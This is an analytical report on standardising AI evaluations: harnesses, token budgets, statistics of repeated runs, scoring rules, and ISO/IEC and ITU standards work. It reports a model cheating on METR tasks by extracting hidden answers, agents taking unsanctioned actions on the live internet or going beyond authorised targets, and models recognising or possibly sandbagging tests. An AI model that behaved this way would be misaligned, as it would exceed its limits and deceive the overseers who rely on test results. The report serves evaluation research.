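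One of the more detailed attempts is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members, government AI testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, have also run joint tests, as in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The 2026 guidance covers automatically scored tests. It leaves out red teaming and much of what is specific to testing AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps by themselves.

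The choices in an AI hacking test have rough counterparts in the phone exposure test:

| What the standard must fix | Phone exposure test | AI hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Power density near the body | Ability to take over a certain kind of network |
| System tested | One phone model, in its various operating modes | One version of a model, with safeguards on or off |
| Equipment or harness | Probe, reference antenna | The model's tools, memory and instructions |
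| Elicitation | Antenna settings that could give the highest exposure | Prompts, and how long the model may work |
| Repetition | Correction for drift during the test | Number of runs |
| Scoring rule | Highest average over 1 or 4 cm² | What counts as success, and what counts as cheating |
| Reporting | Result and its uncertainty | The same, plus all the choices above |
| Threshold | Left to national rules | Undecided |

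### The property and the tasks

"Hacking ability" is too vague to measure. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the narrower ability to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A standard could describe such a network precisely enough for another laboratory to build an equivalent one. It would also need an agreed vocabulary, because the terms that ISO, NIST, the ITU and others use for risk and evidence overlap only partly, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*.

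The tasks must then measure the chosen property. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, contains 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a bug and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests called a new function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

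OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. A model that failed these and solved all the others would score 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The benchmark could therefore measure little more real progress.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review that relied mostly on AI agents found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. They could do so because some hidden tests checked too little of the requested feature and accepted incomplete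 work.

A standard would do more good by requiring testers to keep auditing the tasks that models fail, and to correct earlier scores when they find a broken task, than by requiring expert review alone. Three experts checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and that did not prevent these faults.

### Which version, and with which safeguards

Developers sometimes give different versions of a model the same name. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". A newer version that AISI received later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Epoch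 AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an "early" Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" one. A certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would be ambiguous, so a standard would have to require certificates to give an exact version number.

Even a model's version number may not fully identify what was tested. The International Network warns that companies serving the same model can limit how much text it handles at once, or compress it to save money, and either change can weaken its performance.

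Testers also have to decide whether to switch off safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. They usually want them off when measuring what a model can do, because a refusal hides the ability, but they need them on when measuring what the public could do with a product. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. Readers can credit the new model with the improvement only if both models ran with the same safeguards.

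The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more testing of finished applications, because those are what people use. A standard for applications would need to record still more settings, since the company building the application adds its own instructions, data and filters.

### Harness and effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. It produced the clearest example of how much a harness can matter, though it is not a safety test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two sets of scores for the same model on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models.

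The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long. The choice of harness affected scores more than the reasoning effort the tester set. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features, far above its best result without them.

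OpenAI had complained about the benchmark two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the same game. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its products, but its argument is sound if the purpose is to learn what its customers will get. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies, and for that purpose a common, minimal harness makes more sense.

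Both figures are useful if they are kept separate, but the press mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. They should have used Astra's 62.7%.

A standard could prevent such mistakes by requiring a harness that suits the claim being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. To compare models, evaluators should hold the harness and budget constant. To estimate the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should attack as the most capable relevant adversary would. A standards committee could write a lasting specification only for comparisons. The "strongest credible" harness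 changes whenever someone invents a better one, so a committee could at most prescribe a minimum.

The same difficulty affects elicitation. Testers often limit how long a model may work by setting a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text the model reads and writes. According to AISI, no model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* therefore advises evaluators to use large budgets. Budgets also matter outside hacking. The Decoder reports that success rates on software tasks rose by about 25% when AISI increased the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

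AISI deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens in its suite of shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare models over several years. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the newest models can do. A standard could allow both comparison over time and measurement of the newest models' abilities by requiring results at several fixed token budgets. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the report should present that score as a lower bound, as OpenAI recommends.

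Testers can also fit their prompts so closely to particular questions that the score no longer reflects how the model would do on new ones. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, tuning prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions and reporting results only for the ones the testers have not looked at. This rule would be easy to standardise, because an auditor could check it from the test records.

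### How many runs

In AISI's May 2026 results, the newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to show that Mythos was twice as good, because a model doesn't do the same thing every time.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact method finds two limits:

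- At a true rate of 6.7%, ten runs would produce three or more successes only 2.5% of the time.
- At a true rate of 65.2%, ten runs would produce three or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time.

The interval is therefore about 7 to 65%. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives about 26 to 88%, so the two ranges overlap a great deal. If the models were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

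A tester needs about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes nearly 400 runs of each. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so 40 runs could use 4 billion tokens for each model. A standard that required hundreds of runs of a test like this would exclude most laboratories. A more practical standard would specify how precise a result must be for each kind of claim and let testers use fewer runs when the answer is obvious.

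The committee would also have to prescribe how to compare intervals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to believe that one is better. This rule of thumb is cautious and can miss real differences. If one model had finished 12 of 40 runs and the other 24 of 40, their intervals would be about 17 to 47% and 43 to 75%. These overlap, but equally capable models would differ by at least this much only about 1% of the time. A standard should require a direct test of the difference.

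Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. If a model does this 8% of the time, a tester has about a 43% chance of missing it in ten runs, and needs about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most of the actions came from a single model, so the failure was probably rarer, and harder to detect, in the others. The incident also shows that a standard for such tests needs rules on containment, because the tests themselves can hurt people.

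All the cyber-range intervals above describe repeated attempts on one simulated network, so they don't show how a model would do on a different one. Estimating that requires testing the model on many different tasks. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would probably score between 74% and 89% on other questions of the same kind. NIST has proposed a more elaborate statistical model, which it tried on results from 22 AI models. This approach often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

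### What counts as a success

METR, an American non-profit, estimates AI models' "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) gave these tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

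| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers it cheating if a model exploits faults in the test software or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. There are three ways to score such attempts, and each has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating, while counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

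The problem had been much smaller a few months earlier. OpenAI reports that the estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to 6 when METR disqualified the cheating. The choice of rule changed that result by a factor of about two, compared with more than twenty for Sol.

A standard could set a default rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats, and require testers to report how much the result changes under other rules. People would still have to judge borderline cases, and METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. Testers should also report the rate of cheating separately, because a regulator may care more that a model steals hidden answers than whether its time horizon is 11 hours or 71.

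Even without cheating, the same ability can produce very different scores under different scoring rules. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task. Its average score is 30%. If the tester allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the model has to succeed in at least three of five attempts, the chance is 16%. The first rule suits tests of what attackers could do if they can keep trying, and the second suits tests of a product that people must be able to rely on. A standard that didn't specify which rule to use would let developers pick whichever favoured them.

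### Reporting and the threshold

Readers can interpret a test only if the report records all these choices. OpenAI proposes that standards for outside evaluations require reports to state the claim being tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for cheating and similar problems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents this disclosure as groundwork for tests that different institutions can trust.

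ISED adds conflicts of interest to the list. METR, for example, evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A standard can require evaluators to disclose such terms, but they would still depend on the company for access.

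Full disclosure is sometimes dangerous. A set of questions and answers about making biological weapons could help somebody make one, and a method of getting around safeguards is useful to attackers. ISED therefore suggests giving the public less detail than governments and developers receive. A published standard for a biology test could then describe how to write and validate the questions but could not contain them. Anyone can build a crash barrier from a public specification, but two laboratories with different secret questions would have to establish that their tests were equally difficult before comparing results.

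If the standard includes a threshold, it also needs a rule for uncertain results. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls capability thresholds a core part of companies' safety frameworks. If a threshold required a model to finish The Last Ones in less than half of its runs, then on AISI's measured rates GPT-5.5 would pass with 3 of 10 and Mythos Preview would fail with 6 of 10. But both intervals include 50%, so both models would fail if the developer had to prove that its model was below the limit, and both would pass if a regulator had to prove that a model was above it. Statistical analysis can't determine who should bear the burden of proof.

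### Whether a test predicts harm

Clear procedures would remove much of the confusion in the examples above, but other difficulties would remain even if every laboratory ran the same test identically.

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and its tests do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A high score may exaggerate the danger to a bank with a good security team. Real attackers might also use a better harness or help the model when it gets stuck, in which case a low score may understate the danger.

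Crash tests also simplify reality, but road-safety researchers can compare the results with injuries in many real accidents. Far fewer cases of AI misuse have been recorded, and developers may replace a model before anyone has collected enough.

AISI's answer is to make the test more realistic, with active monitoring and simulated defenders, and to track how AI performs on real systems. Regulators can also require evidence that test results hold in real conditions. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this by requiring evaluations to demonstrate "external validity". This puts the burden on the right people, but it doesn't supply the missing data. Without that data, a committee could agree on every detail of a hacking test and still disagree about how much damage a model with a given score would do.

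### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes reason about whether someone is evaluating them, and may behave differently as a result, whereas a car crumples the same way in a test as in a real collision. A model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, to avoid restrictions. It could also behave unusually well in a test of its conduct.

Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by letting it know that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost everything correctly, but that its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising the evaluation in 52% of these samples, against 0% in the comparison condition. The result is reassuring about sandbagging in that test. It also suggests that a model can recognise a common kind of test, which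 makes its good conduct there weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Testers can remove obvious clues that a model is being tested and read the model's reasoning, and a standard could require them to report what they found. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo access to reasoning records. Reading the reasoning depends on companies granting access and on the records continuing to reflect the model's thinking. The International Network points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure that. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to hide them, and no test procedure can easily tell such a model from a well-behaved one.

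### Tests that models have already seen

Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for this contamination by having one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled a task's description and exact fix from the task's ID number alone. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. The audit did not measure how much this raised each score, so nobody can simply subtract the effect.

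The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold much of a test, because a developer can use the published part to generate similar training questions. It suggests that impartial organisations, including the International Network's members, keep the hidden questions.

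Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Outside engineers could examine the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they were public, whereas a developer that fails a secret test has to trust whoever wrote it. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a tester who runs a model on its developer's computers sends the questions there. ISO, IEC and the ITU could hardly include secret questions in drafts that dozens of national bodies read and comment on. They could standardise how an institution creates, protects and audits a hidden test, but another organisation would have to hold the test itself.

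### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI's shorter hacking tasks have nearly reached that point. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

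A test can become too easy for new models within months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, OpenAI's latest model scored 7.8% in July 2026 and 62.7% in September. An ISO/IEC project may take 36 months to reach its approval stage, so a committee that chose the tasks at the start could easily publish a test that every new model passes. According to ITU, some models now change every week, so an annual certificate for one of them is out of date almost immediately.

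Once models reach the maximum score on a test, the test is less useful for ranking them than for checking whether they have crossed a threshold. For example, a score of 100% can still show that a model is able to take over a small, undefended network, but regulators then need a harder test to find out what else it can do.

One remedy is to separate the parts of a standard that need frequent updates from the rest. ISO and IEC could set rules for choosing tasks, calculating uncertainty, handling cheating and reporting results, while an organisation that can work faster maintained the tasks and harnesses and replaced them every few months. Frequent replacement would also reduce contamination, but it would make scores harder to compare over time unless testers ran older models on each new version, as METR did when it expanded its set of tasks.

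A standard could instead cover only reporting, which would avoid most of the arguments about harnesses and tasks. ISED favours flexible templates, partly because developers can learn to game a rigid test. But two laboratories could follow such a template and still report 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. Readers would understand why the figures differed, but a regulator with a limit of 80% would still have to decide which one to use.

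## What ISO, IEC and the ITU have written on AI testing

ISO and IEC have agreed on how a company should manage its AI work, and SC 42, their joint AI subcommittee, is now writing documents on how to test AI systems. The public descriptions of these documents mention no acceptance thresholds and no tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. The ITU has published many AI documents, but most concern telecommunications, and its work on safety testing has hardly gone beyond discussion.

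The main ISO/IEC documents are:

| Document | Subject | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | How to assess an AI system's impact | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify organisations to 42001 | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | How to design certification schemes for AI systems | Draft, comments due by 3 November 2026 |
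| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Testing techniques | Publication stage, late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Publication stage, late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming | Listed by part 8 as an existing standard |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI | Working group's draft, mid-2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Whether benchmarks of AI quality can be graded | In publication, early 2026 |

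### Certificates for companies

According to the ITU, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for AI, set up a process for handling risks, and keep improving both at every stage of development. *International Standards on AI*, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), notes that the organisation also needs a policy on responsible use. OIML coordinates national rules on measuring instruments and follows AI standards because those instruments increasingly contain AI.

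The standard leaves each organisation to decide which tests its models need. Suppose one developer tests every new model for hacking ability, while another has concluded that hacking is a minor risk for its customers and tests only for offensive answers. Both could probably be certified if each had assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a testing process without learning how its models performed.

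The certificate still has some value because a company that has named the people responsible and kept records is easier to hold to account after an accident. A regulator could also later ask for test results as part of those records. Singapore's government supports the standard through an accreditation programme.

ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firms that issue the certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for such firms, and sets rules for their auditors' competence. Certificates from different firms should therefore mean much the same thing.

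Two other documents concern individual systems. ISO/IEC 42005 gives an eight-step method for assessing a system's impact. The company considers whom the system might affect and how, but does not have to measure what the underlying model can do. ISO/IEC 42007 gives guidance on designing a "conformity assessment scheme", the set of rules for a certificate, covering what an assessor checks and who may do the checking. SC 42 is writing it with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

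A health ministry could use ISO/IEC 42007 to set up a certificate for diagnostic software, but it would almost certainly have to choose the tests and pass marks itself, because the document's title describes only a "high-level framework and guidance". OIML urged its member states to comment on the draft through their national standards bodies, evidently because it expected to design certification schemes for meters and scales.

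### The testing series

Parts 2 and 3 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series reached the publication stage in late 2025, according to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks and helps draft SC 42's standards. Part 2 covers testing techniques for use throughout a system's life. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which in engineering means checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs. Its techniques include simulation and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a program behaves.

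Both parts cite MLCommons' benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. This does not require anyone to use the benchmarks or give their scores official standing. It does suggest that MLCommons might maintain the test questions, which quickly become outdated, if ISO and IEC wrote only the lasting rules.

MLCommons would benefit from that arrangement, because the standards would direct users to its products. It also invites people to contribute to its benchmarks without going through the formal ISO process. This gives small firms and universities an easier way to influence AI testing, but it moves some important decisions to a body where countries have no vote.

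SC 42 has also looked into grading. A draft of its technical report on benchmarking, ISO/IEC (2024), examined whether testers could vary benchmarks by a system's complexity and where people use it. For example, a translation tool for tourists might face an easier test than one for surgeons. This is the nearest SC 42 has come to discussing acceptance thresholds, because grades need boundaries. But SC 42 chose a technical report, the weakest type of document, which may contain only information. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 42106* shows the report entering publication in February 2026.

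### Part 8 and its Singaporean origins

Part 8 matters most for AI safety because it covers generative AI, systems that produce text or other content. It grew out of tools that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had made for domestic companies. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) mentions two of them, the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing whether applications built on language models are safe and reliable. VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing* adds a third, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

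Singapore presented part 8 to the press in April 2026, when it hosted SC 42's 17th plenary meeting. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended, including delegations from the United States and China. The Singaporean agencies claimed that part 8 would make test results easier to reproduce and compare (Ler, 2026, *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*).

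SC 42 had accepted part 8 long before the meeting, although news reports called it a proposal. Voting on whether to start the project closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's national standards body, ISS. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from the German body, DIN, dates the start of the work to 12 September 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at the beginning of the preparatory stage and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. National bodies had therefore voted only on whether to start the project and had not yet taken a formal position on the text.

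The agencies also called part 8 an international standard, but ISO has registered it as a technical specification, which is easier to approve. If all 48 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would defeat a full standard, while a technical specification would pass with as many as 16 against. Singapore could therefore win approval for its document even if a sizeable minority opposed it, though governments and courts might give it less weight than a full standard.

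If the 36-month limit runs from September 2025, the working group has until September 2028 to bring the text to its final vote. In his opening address, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that AI standards must keep pace with the technology, that the people writing them must be representative, and that testing deserves more attention. The first two aims can conflict, because newcomers to standards work have sometimes slowed it down.

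SC 42 met again in autumn 2026, apparently in Montreal. Mehr News Agency's *مشارکت پژوهشگاه ارتباطات در تدوین استانداردهای جهانی هوش مصنوعی*, a report in Persian, describes the international AI standards committee meeting there from 26 to 30 October. It quotes the head of the research institute that leads Iran's team on what the team hoped to contribute, but reports no decisions. SC 42 gives the public little information, and gives it late. In September 2026, the newest plenary summary on its page at ISO/IEC JTC 1 was almost two years old, so people outside the national bodies may not learn for some time whether the Montreal meeting moved part 8 forward.

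### What part 8 would settle

According to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body BSI's page on the project, Part 8 will contain definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, in which a person types a request and the system answers in writing. It will cover red teaming, how to analyse and interpret results, and how to document a test. MLCommons says it will also cover what makes a benchmark useful and how to build one.

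AI tests now differ on many of these points. For example, a bank might send 1,000 hostile prompts to its customer chatbot and get 12 improper answers. A good version of part 8 would specify how to choose the prompts, what to count as improper, and how to report the 1.2% failure rate with its uncertainty. Another laboratory could then repeat the test and expect a similar figure. The bank or its regulator would still have to decide whether 1.2% was low enough, because the published scope does not mention an acceptance threshold.

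Results will be more comparable if part 8 sets the number of runs and the effort testers must make than if it only calls for a record of what they did. The public summaries don't make clear which it does.

The words "text-to-text" exclude many tests, such as AISI's hacking tests, which examine agents that do much more than write answers. A committee could stretch part 8 to cover such tests, but the title suggests that Singapore had chatbots and similar applications in mind. This fits the Singapore AI Safety Institute's argument for testing the finished products that people use.

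The public scope of part 8 doesn't mention biological or cyber misuse, or people losing control of a system, but it doesn't rule them out. ISO says that quality assessment "encompasses safety", and a red team could ask a chatbot for help with a weapon just as it could ask for an insult. Part 8 would then treat such help as a product defect, like wrong answers or rudeness. SC 42's 2021 technical report similarly treated bias as a kind of inaccuracy.

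The choice of working group may reinforce this, because SC 42 is writing part 8 jointly with SC 7, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software engineering. Software testers usually check whether a program does what its makers intended. Testing for dangerous capabilities means looking for things that nobody intended and that the developer may not know about, so testers cannot simply compare the results with a specification. They also need specialists in biology or network security, and in some cases access to secrets. Most of SC 7's experience does apply to testing chatbots.

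Parts 2 and 3 also appear to omit thresholds and dangerous capabilities, because MLCommons mentions neither when it describes the methods and ways of organising tests that these parts cover. It says part 8 will cover "safety evaluation". MLCommons also has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, so the drafters have some experience with harmful answers.

### The ITU's workshops and focus groups

The ITU's members have tied its work on AI to telecommunications. Their main decision on AI, *Resolution 214* (2022), concerns AI and "telecommunications/information and communication technologies". The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the secretary-general presented to its council in March, counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including unfinished drafts. Much of the work is about using AI to run networks, judge the quality of phone calls, monitor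 radio spectrum or compress images.

A few of these projects involve testing. One study group has written a standard on methods and metrics for monitoring AI, and another is working on benchmarks for generative AI in telecommunications. A third deals with security threats to AI agents and ways to manage their identities. The inventory lists no project to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

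Participants in a 2025 ITU workshop at AI for Good, the ITU's annual summit in Geneva, noticed that gap. A group on standards wanted work on test environments, data and reproducibility. It also asked for risk assessment that covered misuse in general and AI's links to cyberattacks and biology. A group on institutions complained that organisations shared too little information and that rules adapted too slowly.

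According to the ITU, the groups suggested regular dialogue, technical reports on topics such as test environments, and a comparison of existing standards on AI testing. The standards group thought that the dialogue should concentrate on security tests for frontier models, and that the ITU might start "pre-standardisation" talks in a focus group, a temporary body that gathers experts before anyone drafts a Recommendation. These modest remedies were a reasonable place to begin because standards bodies don't yet agree on the terms, but none would have required a laboratory to change how it tests.

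The ITU did launch a focus group a year later, on a different subject, the trustworthiness of AI agents. It announced the group on 9 July 2026, citing the danger that agents might impersonate people or take decisions nobody had authorised. Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, reports that the group's experts will look for ways to make agents recognisable, keep them within limits and hold them answerable to the people they act for.

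Identity is a natural subject for the ITU because phones already have to identify themselves to networks run by other companies. An agent that books a hotel room will have to do something similar. Companies need a common method for this, so they have a commercial reason to adopt one, which they mostly lack for safety tests. Keeping an agent within limits is harder. A hotel can quickly check an agent's credentials, but they don't show whether the agent will ignore its instructions. That would take a test of the agent's behaviour, and it is unclear whether the focus group will develop one.

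Some governments have wanted the ITU to do more on safety. *New Res (AI)*, from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional organisation of governments, lists its joint proposal for a new resolution on standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness". An expert from China Telecom led the proposal, with support from India, Malaysia and Iran. The proposed text covered only telecommunications and information technology. Such a resolution gives the ITU's study groups a mandate, but they would still have to write and agree any test.

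### What governments decided in Doha

The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference meets every four years and can widen the organization's mandate. The 2026 conference ended in Doha on 27 November. ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* announced that governments had achieved "consensus on AI", as well as on network resilience and communications on the Moon.

According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), governments want to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. The announced consensus does not include testing AI models for safety. Study groups can do some work on security tests under the priority on secure AI, but they had already started working on the security of agents before the conference.

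CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its legal record. The ITU let only authorised users read the provisional text, so outsiders could not at first compare the new wording on AI with the 2022 wording. Before the conference, the known disputes were mostly about the ITU's role in running the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit, opposed proposals to extend the ITU's remit into areas that other technical bodies handle. Governments and companies that share this view would probably also resist an ITU standard for testing frontier AI.

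### The Seoul Statement

ISO, IEC and the ITU had made a joint promise on AI a year earlier. They issued the Seoul Statement on 2 December 2025, at a summit in South Korea with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments:

1. to include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning how people and institutions use a technology as well as how it works
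2. to understand better how standards and human rights affect each other
3. to strengthen a community of many kinds of participants that writes and applies AI standards
4. to improve cooperation between governments and companies on training and skills

The first commitment could affect testing the most. A committee that took it seriously might require testers to study how nurses use a diagnostic system on a busy ward, as well as how many scans it reads correctly. The second is a promise to learn, and it doesn't specify which rights a standard should protect or what a committee should do when countries disagree about them.

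The third commitment could change who writes the standards, if the organisations pay for it. A charity with five hours a week for standards work needs money and staff more than an invitation. The announcements include no budget or deadline, and the voting rules stay the same. The organisations and their members already do what the fourth commitment describes. During the April 2026 plenary, for example, Singapore's agencies ran workshops on AI standards for other Southeast Asian countries.

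None of the four commitments requires anyone to write a particular test. The three organisations' more concrete joint work so far includes a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, to which IEEE also contributes, and two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. The database should help a company discover that two documents define "robustness" differently, but someone would still have to persuade the committees to change one of the definitions.

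In ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*, Seizo Onoe, who heads the ITU's standardisation bureau, calls standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by". The ISO/IEC voting rules reflect a less ambitious view, since they discount a negative vote based on principle alone, and the Seoul Statement did not change that rule.

### Where agreement has come easily

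SC 42 has agreed most easily on vocabulary, management and ways of describing a system. Its members have agreed on definitions of AI and bias, a classification of the information developers should disclose about their systems, and guidance for managing risk. They also agree readily on how to organise their work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the record of their October 2024 meeting, lists 34 resolutions, which members passed unanimously unless otherwise stated. The first supported the joint group with CASCO.

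These subjects matter. A regulator in Brazil cannot use a test report from Japan if the two countries define "bias" differently, and the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act draws on the same ISO/IEC texts. But the members give up little by agreeing on them, because a company that adopts the definitions can keep selling its product and a government can still decide what to allow or ban.

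The members of IEC and IEEE went a little further when they agreed on a detailed procedure for the phone exposure test, though they left the limit to each country. Part 8 will be the first good opportunity to see whether SC 42 can do the same for generative AI. If Singapore's draft contains firm rules on repetition and elicitation, some companies' current tests will fall short, which will give those companies a reason to object.

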